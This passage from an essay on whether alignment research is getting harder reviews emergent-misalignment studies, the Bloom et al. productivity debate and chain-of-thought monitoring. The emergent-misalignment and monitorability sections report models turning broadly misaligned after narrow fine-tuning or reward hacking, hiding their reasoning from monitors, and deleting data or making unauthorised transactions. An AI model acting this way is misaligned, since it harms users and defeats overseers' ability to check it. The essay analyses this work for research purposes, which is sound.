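Experiments therefore took less compute and fewer attempts. Training compute per word of data is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a model one sixty-fourth the size needs about one sixty-fourth of the compute. At the higher rate of 40 per cent, collecting 100 misaligned answers takes 250 attempts, compared with about 1,700 at 6 per cent. The two savings can't be multiplied together, because the smallest models give misaligned answers less often than the larger ones.

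Turner and colleagues also showed that a very small change to a model is enough to cause the misbehaviour. Researchers often fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra numbers added to the model's existing weights. The smallest kind is a rank-1 adapter. For a weight matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it has 10,000 adjustable numbers, while the full matrix has 25 million. Having fewer numbers to examine makes it easier to look for the cause of the misbehaviour inside the model.

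Other teams soon found more ways to produce the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists incorrect advice in many domains, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and data whose individual examples look harmless, such as aesthetic preferences. Some researchers explained the effect with existing interpretability tools, and others looked for ways to prevent it.

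Experiments that needed few resources also made earlier claims easier to check. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reused Turner and colleagues' rank-1 set-up and financial advice data on a model with 14 billion parameters. They trained it on risky advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to stop the misbehaviour, and it did not return when they went back to the risky advice. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could make the model misbehave again. They also found that the sudden internal changes reported in earlier work did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

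Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, scoring more than a million responses. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the open models did so consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three more showed the effect with one random seed but not with another. The earlier results from small models are consistent with this, because Turner and colleagues trained theirs on bad advice instead of code. The replication suggests that small-scale experiments needed the new datasets, since insecure code alone would often have produced no misalignment to study.

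The same team found that developers could often prevent the problem simply by stopping training earlier. In the seven training runs on open models that led to misalignment, the models had learned on average 93 per cent of the coding task before they began to misbehave.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report a useful way to predict how well a fine-tuned model will behave on particular questions from the model's internal activity on those questions before fine-tuning. They also tried different learning schedules, hoping the model could learn the narrow task equally well without misbehaving elsewhere, but found no strong examples. Other researchers now know that this search produced little.

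The shared measure has been less successful. According to Domingues and colleagues, most studies still use the original approach, in which another AI model scores answers to a small set of questions, sometimes fewer than ten. The resulting rates vary with the questions, the scoring model and the thresholds, and can reflect a general loss of ability rather than misalignment.

*Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports experiments that trained models on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences. The usual scoring method classed 5.9 and 4.5 per cent of coherent answers as misaligned. The paper compares these rates with 4.0 per cent in a study that trained on deliberately bad code, and concludes that harmless data can cause emergent misalignment. But nearly a quarter of the aesthetic-preference model's answers were incoherent, so the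 training may also have damaged the model in ways that the score does not distinguish from misalignment.

Most of the later findings are smaller than the first. The original result showed that a narrow change in training could affect behaviour almost everywhere, while much of the later work adds another trigger, another model or a correction. But early stopping is probably more useful to developers than the original finding, and misalignment from reward hacking is arguably more worrying, because it can happen without anyone choosing harmful data.

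This history resembles a moonshot in Carnehl and Schneider's model, with one distant discovery followed by easier work on the questions around it. It is good evidence that early results can make later experiments easier, but weaker evidence of a φ above 0, because nobody has counted the effort behind each result or weighed the smaller findings against the larger ones. It is also little evidence about whether the next discovery as surprising as the first will be easier to make.

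### Do alignment researchers build on one another?

Early results make later ones easier only if researchers build on them. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that alignment researchers mostly fail to "stack". Researchers stack, in his sense, if quadrupling a skilled team would let it finish in about a quarter of the time. In his view, people who can make progress on alignment are rare, and each relies on personal intuitions that lead in a new direction. He thinks colleagues and support staff can speed such a person up only a little.

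He illustrates the worry with a deliberately crude model in which every leading researcher's approach would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years of work on it. Success then comes 30 years after the first of them started, however many others join later. In this model, past work helps only the person who did it, even though easy results haven't run out and researchers aren't duplicating each other's work.

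One reply was that most directions probably lead nowhere, and nobody knows which ones until someone tries them. Adding researchers then makes success more likely, even if they never help each other. If each direction independently has a 5 per cent chance of working, ten researchers trying different directions have a 40 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and 50 have a 92 per cent chance. Another commenter had simulated a case in which a few directions are worth far more than the rest, and found that the value of the best one rose roughly in proportion to the number tried. The same commenter conceded that Soares would still be right about timing if every direction takes some minimum number of years.

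Both replies defend adding researchers, but neither shows that past results make new ones easier to get. They describe many independent bets, which is compatible with a φ of 0.

Others questioned whether the problem lies in alignment itself. One pointed out that few collective projects of any kind finish four times as fast with four times as many people, so Soares may have set an unrealistic standard. Another blamed the community's habits, saying that people prefer to reinvent ideas in their own terms, whereas academic journals make authors build on earlier work. A third said that newcomers feel the opposite pressure, because they believe they must fit into someone else's agenda to get funding.

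One suggested test of whether a field is crowded is how often researchers find that someone has already examined their idea. By that test, the ELK contest was crowded, since many of its proposals overlapped. Soares's picture of people scattering in all directions therefore seems less accurate once a group has set out a specific problem and asked for solutions.

His claim fits best where researchers disagree about what the problem is and have no shared way to check an answer, as in much theoretical work on what an aligned agent would be. Newcomers can read the earlier arguments, but they often have to accept a whole framework before they can use any of its results. The claim fits worst where a result comes with data and code that other researchers can run.

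Emergent misalignment is somewhere in between. Researchers readily reuse each other's datasets and questions, but they have built less on each other's explanations of the effect. Some attribute it to a misaligned persona that training strengthens, others to the intentions that the data imply, and others to the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues say that nobody can test these explanations against each other, because each rests on a different combination of code, data, models and training methods.

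Their benchmark, EMERGE, is meant to fix this. It applies one procedure to eight models and 13 datasets and scores eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, using 3,202 test items. Models with nearly the same overall rate on the original questions misbehaved in quite different ways, a difference that a single score had not shown. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, so the results do not show how much the outcome varies with the random seed. The seed determined the outcome for three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models.

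## The case that the set of problems keeps changing

The third view is that the set of problems in a subfield does not stay the same for long, whereas in the depletion and standing-on-shoulders views, researchers gradually work through one set. A new kind of AI system can raise questions that nobody could have studied before, some of them easy, and can make answers about older systems irrelevant. If this happens often, the supply of easy results depends more on how AI systems change than on how much work researchers have already done.

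In the idea production function, φ measures only the effect of past results. New systems change α, which sets how much a given effort yields, and they can shrink the stock of past results, A. Suppose a subfield's stock doubles while a new kind of model makes every experiment take twice as much work. If φ is 0, output per researcher halves, but anyone who assumed that α was constant would conclude that φ is −1.

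### How researchers exhaust one field and open another

*Research cycles* (Bramoullé and Saint-Paul, 2010) models researchers who divide their time between improving existing fields and opening new ones. The paper presents the model as a foundation for the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's theory of science, in which long periods of work within a paradigm (a shared set of assumptions and methods) alternate with revolutions that replace it.

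A working-paper version, Bramoullé and Saint-Paul (2007), sets out the steps. Each field has a potential ω, which is the value of its first paper. Once the field has grown from its initial size n̄ to size n, a further paper is worth

ω − β ln(n/n̄)

where β sets how quickly returns fall. A unit of time produces one paper in an existing field or γ papers in a new one, and γ is below 1 because opening a field takes more work. Nobody knows a new field's potential until someone has opened it.

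An earlier version, Bramoullé and Saint-Paul (2006), simulates the model with β = 0.3, γ = 0.7, n̄ = 2 and potentials spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the best possible field, a further paper is worth 1 at first, and this value drops by about 0.21 each time the field doubles in size. If we ignore citations, opening new fields yields an average of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 per unit of time. Researchers therefore stay in the best field until a further paper is worth 0.35, when the field has grown from 2 to about 17.5. A field of average potential grows only to 3.3, and the 35 per cent of fields with a potential below 0.35 get no further work.

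The first papers in a good field are worth the most, but researchers who open fields get lower returns on average than those who arrive next, because many new fields turn out to be poor. Those who arrive next can see which fields are promising and work on them while they are still nearly empty. In the full model, researchers also value citations from later papers in their field, which gives them more reason to open new fields.

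Research may settle into a steady mix of opening new fields and working in them, or it may swing between the two. With the numbers above, each unit of time spent opening fields leads to about 2.3 units of work in those fields in the next period, so the swings grow. This sequence shows the growth, starting with 0.25 new fields (the model treats the number of fields as continuous) and with one unit of research time per period.

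| Period | Time on existing fields | Time on opening fields | New fields opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 17% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 39% | 61% | 0.43 |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 4 | 43% | 57% | 0.40 |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 6 | 33% | 67% | 0.47 |

The many fields opened in period 2 keep all the researchers busy throughout period 3 and part of period 4. In the published simulation, gaps in which nobody opens a field last one or two periods and are up to six periods apart. When β is 0.2, so that fields run out more slowly, the gaps sometimes last five periods.

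The model assumes much of what supporters of the third view need to prove. It draws every new field's potential from the same distribution, so promising fields never become scarce. If researchers open the best fields first, good fields run out instead of good problems.

The model also assumes that old fields close once researchers open new ones. Without citations, this assumption is unnecessary, because researchers open a new field only when nothing left in the old ones is worth more. But the results from an exhausted field can still be true and useful, so the model explains why researchers leave a field but doesn't show that its results become obsolete.

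Alignment also differs from Bramoullé and Saint-Paul's model, in which researchers choose when to open a field, because AI developers release new kinds of systems whether or not anyone has finished studying the old ones. Alignment researchers may therefore leave a field while it still has easy results.

### Whether a growing field branches

One suggestion is that a field also gains open questions as it grows, because it branches. If every answer raises two new questions, a field that starts with one question has 11 open questions after ten answers and 101 after a hundred.

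A field can run out of easy questions even as its total number of open questions grows. Suppose a field starts with ten easy questions, every answer raises two new questions, and one new question in ten is easy. Each answer uses up one easy question and adds 0.2 on average, so researchers will answer about 12.5 easy questions before they have to turn to hard ones. For the supply to last, each answer must raise at least one new easy question on average.

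Branching also divides researchers' attention. If they split their time evenly among the open questions, each question gets 9 per cent of it when there are 11 and 1 per cent when there are 101. A branching field can therefore keep producing results while making slower progress on any particular problem. This matters for alignment if safety depends on solving a few specific problems, because easy results on other problems would not solve those.

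### A new source of easy results: models' written reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several AI developers, research institutes and universities argued that these steps offered a new opportunity for safety. An automated monitor could read them and flag signs that a model intended to misbehave.

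People could already ask earlier models to explain their steps, but training had pushed that text to look helpful and harmless, like everything else the models wrote. Developers train reasoning models mainly on whether the final answer is good, which puts less direct pressure on the steps to look harmless. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, information moves through the layers in one direction, and only the written text can carry a later layer's results back to an earlier one. A long enough series of steps therefore has to pass through the text, although people may not be able to understand it.

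Some useful results then took little work. Korbak and colleagues describe how researchers built monitors by prompting existing language models, and how the reasoning of misbehaving models often described the misbehavior explicitly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a similarly easy measurement, using a prompt that lets any capable language model score how legible the reasoning is and how fully it covers the steps to the answer. These results concern new models, so they were not left over from an earlier period.

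The position paper called the opportunity fragile because changes in training or model design could remove it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) similarly says we have it "due to good fortune rather than inevitability".

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) of GPT-6 Astra stated that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added that the evidence came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall to violate safety restrictions. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that Astra can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning, so it needs written reasoning less often.

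The cause is in dispute. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, reports that part of Astra uses a looped design, which passes information through the same layers several times without writing anything down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the loops to keep the reasoning readable, and that he expected monitoring to become harder for other reasons. In November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reported that better initial training and some design changes let models reason more without writing, while later training can give them more control over what they write. They describe their measures as imperfect but expect monitoring to get harder as models improve.

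Some findings became outdated within months. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* covers a March 2026 study in which most models rarely managed to change their written reasoning when told to. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, Astra managed it more often than not in a similar test later. Developers can't assume that the March result holds for Astra, even if it was right about the models tested.

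New systems also raised new questions. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tests two small looped models. In the standard setting, going from four loops to eight left the larger model's average monitorability score almost unchanged (74.7 to 74.8 per cent) and slightly lowered the smaller one's (73.5 to 71.3 per cent). Much larger models may behave differently. Researchers who began by measuring monitorability are now trying to restore it. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This training improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor.

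This history is good evidence that a new kind of system can create easy problems. These problems were easy partly because of earlier work, since researchers could easily build monitors only once they had capable language models to use. The later difficulty is harder to explain by depletion. Astra is harder to monitor because the model is different, and that would be true even if nobody had published the early papers.

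### Obsolete methods: side effects in small simulated worlds

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues listed five practical research problems in their 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One was avoiding negative side effects, as when a robot told to carry a box across a room knocks over a vase in its way. The instructions cover only the box, and nobody can list in advance everything the robot should leave alone.

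Researchers studied this problem in small simulated worlds, often grids of a few dozen squares. In one typical task, an agent has to reach a goal, and a box blocks the shortest route. If the agent pushes the box into a corner, the box can never be moved out. A slightly longer route leaves the box movable, but an agent that earns points only for reaching the goal quickly has no reason to take that route.

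One proposed remedy deducts points when an action makes some arrangements of the world unreachable. Another remedy deducts points when an action changes how well the agent could pursue other goals. Neither requires anyone to name specific objects, such as boxes or vases.

A program can calculate the first penalty exactly in a tiny world. An agent and a box on 20 squares have only 380 possible arrangements, so the program can check them all. But a folder of 100 files, each of which an agent might keep or delete, has about 10^30. Researchers developed approximations for larger simulated worlds, so size alone did not make the approach useless.

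Language models changed the problem more fundamentally. The agents in the small worlds had no information about what people value, so the penalty had to substitute for it. A language model has learned from text that people dislike losing their files, and a developer can tell it not to delete anything without permission. The remaining difficulty is getting the model to recognise harmful effects in unfamiliar situations and to avoid them even when causing them would help it finish a task.

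Developers still test for side effects. OpenAI says it tested Astra for potentially destructive actions, such as data loss and unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and workplace settings, and found significantly fewer than with GPT-5.6 Sol. The question is close to the one from 2016, but OpenAI doesn't mention a penalty for unreachable arrangements in its summary. This suggests that a description of a problem can outlast the methods researchers first devised for it, though one company's summary isn't enough to show that the older methods have disappeared. They could become useful again if developers build agents that learn mostly from rewards instead of text.

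### Would a new paradigm void present work?

Wentworth, who argued that alignment researchers prefer easy problems, also expects most of their current results to lose their value. He thinks a field's progress depends on solving a few big, hard problems, and that if the current paradigm cannot solve one of them, progress on smaller problems within it will probably not carry over to the paradigm that can. He considers it extremely obvious that alignment will change paradigms before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He doubts that the most advanced systems will run on neural networks or reason in human language, and he has trouble naming any current alignment technique that would work on systems that do neither.

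A critic replied that many fields advance mainly through small improvements that combine easily. In AI development, researchers can improve the training data, the network design and the training procedure separately, and most of the gains add up. The critic also gave medicine and computer chess as examples. Paradigm changes only occasionally invalidate a lot of work in such fields.

Wentworth answered that these fields had already solved their hard central problems, so only small ones remained. The critic replied that many people in AI had not noticed when this happened. If researchers can't tell whether the central problem is already solved, it may be reasonable to keep working within a paradigm that isn't obviously sufficient.

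Much of the disagreement is about timing. The critic thinks current methods might be enough to build AI systems that can take over all research from people, and that those systems could then deal with any later paradigm. Current results would need to last only until that handover. Wentworth thinks a safe handover requires first solving the central problem, because the systems might produce research that looks sound to people but fails on more advanced AI. If he is right, even many easy results that work only on current models would contribute little to making the handover safe.

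A mechanical engineer in the discussion described a pattern that falls between the two positions. Gearboxes were once a major obstacle in robotics, then motor power and real-time processing speed were, and now vision and batteries are. Once engineers had largely overcome an obstacle, work on it turned into minor refinement. Today's robots still need gearboxes, so earlier solutions remained useful after the main problem changed.

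### Jumps between generations, declines within them

If the third view is right, output per researcher should jump after a new kind of model appears and then fall until the next one. With a constant number of researchers, depletion alone would produce a continuing fall, and standing on shoulders alone would produce a continuing rise. Neither would explain jumps that coincide with new kinds of model.

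Suppose a researcher produces 8 results in the first year after a new kind of model appears, then 4, 2 and 1 in the next three years. If a new kind appears every four years and the pattern repeats, the average stays at 3.75 results a year. Someone who looked at a single generation would see rapid depletion, even though four-year averages would show no decline. Economists face a similar problem when new product lines replace old ones.

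To test the prediction, researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as a new kind of model. Otherwise, they could always find one to explain a jump after it happened. They would also have to measure effort, because a new kind of model attracts more people as well as making some results easier. Some jumps have other causes. Emergent misalignment research, for example, grew quickly after a surprising experiment on an existing type of model.

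Researchers could end up with less usable knowledge if new kinds of model appeared more often, even though they would find results faster. If a new kind appears every two years instead of every four, the researcher in the example averages 6 results a year instead of 3.75. But if each new kind makes half of all existing results obsolete, the number that still apply just before each change settles at 24 instead of 30.

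## Is falling research productivity caused by used-up ideas?

Most alignment subfields are too young to have decades of records on effort and results, but some industries have them. Bloom and colleagues collected many of these records in a study released in 2017 and published in 2020, and found that research productivity had fallen almost everywhere they looked. Used-up ideas could explain this, but so could the choice of units, weaker recruits, longer training or changes in the companies that do the research.

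### How Bloom and colleagues measured output and effort

Bloom and colleagues converted research spending into a number of researchers by dividing it by the average earnings of college-educated men, even though some of the money pays for equipment.

Their measure of output varied from case to case:

- For the US economy, they used growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain.
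- For computer chips, they used Moore's law, the regularity that the number of transistors on a processor doubles about every two years. They treated this as steady growth of 35 per cent a year.
- For crops, they used growth in yield per acre.
- For listed companies, they used growth in sales, stock market value, employment or sales per worker.

They then estimated how research productivity changes as A, here the level of whatever researchers are trying to improve, rises. They used the percentage-growth form of the idea production function, with λ = 1:

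(dA/dt)/A = α A^(−β) S

Multiplying both sides by A gives the usual form, with φ = 1 − β.

Since research productivity is α A^(−β), it falls by about β per cent for every 1 per cent rise in A. We can therefore estimate β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of A, which gives 6.8/35, or about 0.2, for chips and 5.1/1.5, or 3.4, for the US economy.

| Case | Rise in effort | Yearly change in research productivity | β | φ (if λ = 1) |
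|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, since the 1930s | 23-fold | −5.1% | 3.4 | −2.4 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Corn, seed research only, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −9.9% | 7.2 | −6.2 |
| Cotton, seed research only, 1969–2009 | 10.6-fold | −3.4% | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Cotton, seeds and crop protection, 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | +1.3% | −0.9 | 1.9 |
| Sales of 469 listed firms, three decades | 3.8-fold | −11.1% | 1.1 | −0.1 |

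Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, even though φ is much higher for chips (0.8) than for the economy (−2.4). Each time the number of transistors on a chip doubles, a researcher can add 74 per cent more transistors a year. For the economy, each doubling of TFP cuts what a researcher adds by 81 per cent. Bloom and colleagues explain that productivity fell quickly in chip research because research effort grew quickly. Demand for better chips was strong enough to make the extra researchers worth paying for.

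The listed firms show a similar contrast, since their research productivity fell by 11 per cent a year with a φ close to 0.

These values of φ depend on the assumption that α stayed constant. If advances in materials science made chip research easier, the calculation counts that help as an effect of earlier chip research, so 0.8 may be too high. Allowing for duplication makes less difference. With λ = 0.75, φ is about 0.85 for chips and −1.7 for the economy.

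In the two cotton rows, the same yields give a φ of −1.5 or 1.9 depending on which research one counts, because spending on seeds grew much faster than spending on seeds and crop protection together. Someone measuring an alignment subfield would face a similar choice, such as whether research effort in adversarial robustness includes the engineers who test a company's products for weaknesses.

New drugs give more direct evidence that results now take more research effort, because Bloom and colleagues counted them without converting the counts into percentages. Between 1970 and 2014, effort rose ninefold and research productivity, the number of approved drugs per unit of effort, fell fivefold. Duplication would explain only part of this fall, since setting λ to 0.75 to allow for it reduces the yearly decline from 3.5 to 2.0 per cent. Productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007 and then partly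 recovered, which we would not expect from simple depletion.

### Doublings or transistors

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the result for chips depends on what counts as one idea. If each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, an idea took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. But if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, researchers produced about 1.16 million times as many ideas a year in 2014 as in 1971. Since research effort rose 18-fold, research productivity would then have risen 64,000-fold.

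Both figures describe the same growth and fit the same φ. If A is the number of transistors and φ is 0.8, the number of transistors added per researcher is proportional to A^0.8, and percentage growth per researcher is proportional to A^(−0.2). When A rises 1.16-million-fold, the first increases about 71,000-fold and the second falls about 16-fold. The small differences from the figures above come from rounding β.

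φ changes only if A counts something else, such as doublings. A processor in 1971 had about 2,300 transistors, which is 11 doublings from a single transistor, and later growth added another 20. The stock of doublings therefore grew 2.8-fold while doublings per researcher fell 18-fold, which gives a φ of about −2.8. The same 43 years of chip research can be a strong case of either standing on shoulders or fishing out, depending on what A counts.

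In the published version, Bloom and colleagues argue that errors in measuring output are unlikely to overturn their conclusion. Effort typically grew by 5 to 7 per cent a year, so it doubled every 10 to 15 years. Research productivity would have stayed constant only if the growth rate of output had doubled just as often, and nobody has observed that. This is a good reply to the objection that they underestimated percentage growth, but it does not explain why percentages are the right unit. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a brief comment on the working paper, also questions that choice of unit.

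For crops, it matters much less whether growth is measured in absolute or percentage terms. Guzey and colleagues point out that yields have grown roughly linearly, by about the same amount each year. Research effort on corn seeds grew 23-fold, so each researcher now adds far less to corn yields, both in bushels per acre and as a percentage.

Guzey and colleagues also criticise Bloom and colleagues for switching units between cases. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted years of life saved instead of percentage gains, because life expectancy has tended to rise linearly. Guzey and colleagues calculate that research productivity fell 1.9-fold if each medical idea raises life expectancy by a fixed percentage, but rose 1.2-fold if life expectancy grows with the logarithm of the number of ideas. They prefer the logarithmic assumption because the risk of death climbs steeply with age, so each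 extra year of life should take more ideas than the last.

They object to the figure for the whole economy for a different reason, arguing that TFP is a poor measure of innovation because it also responds to recessions, management and how well an economy allocates its resources. US TFP fell by about 2 per cent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a processor rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. One bad decade matters less in a trend that starts in the 1930s, but the problem can last for decades, as in Italy, where TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970. The φ of −2.4 is therefore weaker evidence about ideas than the figures for corn, where the measure of output is close to what the researchers were trying to improve.

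The same dispute could arise in an alignment subfield without an agreed unit of progress. Suppose interpretability researchers identify features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to recognisable concepts. A researcher used to identify 100 features a year in a model with 10,000. With better tools, a researcher now identifies 1,000 a year in a model with a million. Productivity measured by the number of features identified has risen tenfold, but productivity measured by the share of the model's features identified has fallen tenfold, from 1 per cent a year to 0.1 per cent.

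The better unit depends on what the results are for. The share explained matters more if a developer needs to find one dangerous feature wherever it is. The number of features may be enough for learning general principles from examples.

### A subfield as a product line

Research productivity could fall in every product line without falling across the whole economy, provided people keep inventing new lines. Electricity replaced steam power, and semiconductors and gene editing came later. Bloom and colleagues considered an extreme case in which nobody can improve an existing product, so all growth comes from new ones. Even then, if new lines were as easy to create as before, a 23-fold rise in research effort should have produced much faster growth, but TFP growth slowed.

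Other economists had suggested from the same figures that research productivity might be constant for each product and only appear to fall in the total. A growing economy has more products, so the number of researchers working on each one may stay the same even as the total number of researchers rises. This is why Bloom and colleagues also studied single products such as corn and computer chips.

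Alignment research could produce the same illusion. Suppose it grows from 10 researchers in two subfields to 100 in 20 subfields, and each subfield always has five researchers and advances by 10 per cent a year. Someone who divided the average rate of progress by the total number of researchers would conclude that productivity had fallen tenfold, although it had stayed the same in every subfield.

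A slowdown in one subfield is weak evidence that alignment research as a whole is slowing. Guzey and colleagues quote an interview in which Nicholas Bloom says it seems obvious that individual areas will slow down, and that the real question is whether enough new fields appear to offset this. If a subfield is like a product line, evidence that it has slowed may be a reason to start another one.

Bloom and colleagues acknowledge one gap in their argument. The additional researchers might all have gone into improving existing products, while a small, constant number created new ones as easily as before. They think this unlikely because they know of no growth model in which the number creating new products stays constant as the population grows. It seems more plausible in alignment, because funders and supervisors often find it easier to assess proposals in established subfields. Newcomers could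 therefore crowd into those subfields even while new ones remained easy to start.

### Evidence from firms that points the other way

Klüppel and Knott (2023), in *Are ideas being fished out?*, tested the depletion explanation directly. They estimated how US firms' production of new knowledge depends on their research labour and the existing stock of knowledge. They found that a larger stock increases production, whereas it would reduce production if ideas were being fished out.

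They support this with two further observations. The best-performing firm's research productivity has risen over time, whereas depletion should make research harder even for the best firms. Research productivity also still declines from year to year after they account for knowledge and research labour, so something else seems to be lowering it.

Neither observation is decisive. The best of a larger group of firms will tend to be better by chance alone, just as the best of 100 random draws usually beats the best of ten. The unexplained yearly decline includes anything that affects all firms at once, which could include the depletion of shared opportunities. A firm that knows more than its rivals can be more productive even while research gets harder for the whole industry.

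Fort and colleagues, who found that patents per unit of research input have risen across US firms, also estimated the percentage increase in patents from a 1 per cent increase in research inputs. This percentage has stayed flat or risen over time. If duplication had been getting worse, we would expect this percentage to have fallen.

Fort and colleagues separate two steps that Bloom and colleagues combine, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth. Suppose a firm grows by 3 per cent a year, with 1 point coming from its patented ideas and 2 points from everything else, such as rising demand. Later, its ideas still contribute 1 point, but everything else contributes half a point. If its research effort has not changed, dividing total growth by effort gives a 50 per cent fall in research productivity, even though its researchers contribute as much as before. Fort and colleagues found this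 kind of decline.

This may explain why the two groups disagree about firms. Bloom and colleagues added data on US manufacturers to the published version and again found that research productivity fell, by 7.8 per cent a year, or by 6.0 per cent when they counted scientists instead of spending. For firms, they measure company growth, which depends on much more than ideas. Patents are a more direct measure of ideas, unless firms have started patenting smaller inventions.

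Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, repeated the firm-level analysis for China and Germany and found declines in both countries, so the pattern is not limited to the United States. But because they used the same approach, their results don't show whether firms' growth is a good measure of ideas.

### Less able entrants and slower companies

To allow for less able entrants, Bloom and colleagues measure research effort as spending divided by average graduate pay, so recruits who earn less count for less. They acknowledge that growing college attendance may have lowered graduates' average ability, and therefore their average pay. Dividing by pay that is too low would overstate effort and exaggerate the fall in research productivity. The results were similar when they divided by national income per person instead.

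The correction works only where pay reflects research ability, which is doubtful in alignment. It would count a researcher who accepts a low salary at a non-profit as a fraction of one at an AI company, even if the non-profit researcher is better.

Guzey and colleagues argue that talent could have declined a lot in chip research. They suppose that the most talented people moved into software, so the typical chip researcher went from being better than 99.75 per cent of the population to better than 99.25 per cent. They estimate from studies of mathematically gifted young people that this could cut ideas per person to a quarter.

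This is one step in a calculation meant to show that the 18-fold figure is fragile:

| Adjustment | Remaining rise in effort |
|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues' main estimate | 18-fold |
| Leave out research unrelated to semiconductors | 8-fold |
| Assume that half the remaining research concerns other uses of semiconductors | 4-fold |
| Assume that less talented researchers have a quarter as many ideas | none |
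| Assume that older, more bureaucratic companies make research twice as hard | effort halves |

Bloom and colleagues made the first adjustment themselves, as a check. The other three are guesses, and all of them lower the estimate. Bloom and colleagues also tried a broader measure of chip research, which raises the estimate to 26-fold. Guzey and colleagues describe the exercise as hypothetical and think it extremely unlikely that the effort needed for each doubling really stayed constant. Still, the exercise shows that several moderate errors can multiply into a large one.

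The suspicion in the last row also appears on the blog Nintil. In Bloom and colleagues' data, research productivity falls about 350-fold if one counts only Intel, which led the blogger to wonder whether some companies had got worse at research. The blogger accepts that easy discoveries have run out in physics but doubts that this explains the decline in chip research productivity.

However, Intel is a poor test of either idea. In 1971 it was a new company with 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending, and the industry's 35 per cent yearly growth did not depend on Intel alone. Intel's research budget grew as it became a very large company, so dividing the industry's growth rate by that budget guarantees an enormous fall in measured research productivity.

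Bloom and colleagues mention two more possible causes. Established firms may be doing more research to protect their market position, which would add to spending without adding much to growth. Governments may also be funding too little basic research. Research would then be less productive because companies had too few earlier results to build on, which is almost the opposite of depletion.

### The burden of knowledge

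Past results can also slow research by giving newcomers more to learn. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones who co-wrote the main study) called this the burden of knowledge in 2009. He found that inventors were getting their first patent at a later age and working in larger teams. Both would follow if people needed more years of study to reach the edge of a field and could each master only a narrower part of it.

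The burden of knowledge grows with the stock of past results, so it lowers φ in the idea production function, just as depletion does. But the two require different responses. Good textbooks, better software or an AI model that can explain the literature would lighten the burden of knowledge, but they would not replace the easy problems that earlier researchers had already solved.

A rough calculation suggests how large the burden could be. If training takes ten years of a 40-year working life instead of five, the researcher has 30 productive years instead of 35, a loss of 14 per cent. If each project also needs two specialists instead of one person, output per researcher halves. Together these cut lifetime output per person by a factor of about 2.3, which is substantial but much smaller than the 18-fold fall for chips or the 41-fold fall for the US economy.

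The burden should be lighter in a young alignment subfield. Papers on emergent misalignment, for example, go back only to early 2025, though newcomers also need a background in machine learning. The burden may be heavier in theoretical work, because newcomers have to learn its frameworks. A new kind of AI model could reduce the burden if much of the older literature no longer applied.

Tracking individual researchers would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose average output in a subfield falls from four results a year to three, and half its members are newcomers. If the veterans still produce four and the newcomers stay at two, the newcomers are probably less able or have less support. If the newcomers start at two but reach four after a few years, they probably needed time to learn. If both groups produce three, depletion or duplication is more likely. This comparison could still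 mislead because veterans become more skilled with experience, which can hide depletion, and unsuccessful newcomers tend to leave, which can look like learning.

Benjamin Jones's two indicators would be harder to interpret in AI research than in patent records. Teams may grow because training a large model takes many engineers, whether or not each has more to learn. The age at which people publish their first AI paper may rise because physicists and mathematicians are switching fields mid-career, or fall because students can now run experiments on small open models. Either indicator could therefore change for years while the amount a newcomer has to know stays the same.

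## Adversarial robustness: what each further gain has cost

Adversarial robustness is one of the few alignment subfields with a common score that goes back many years, so we can compare its early gains with its later ones.

Someone can change each pixel of a picture too slightly for a person to notice, in a pattern chosen to make an image classifier fail. A classifier that recognised a horse in the original may then label the picture a truck.

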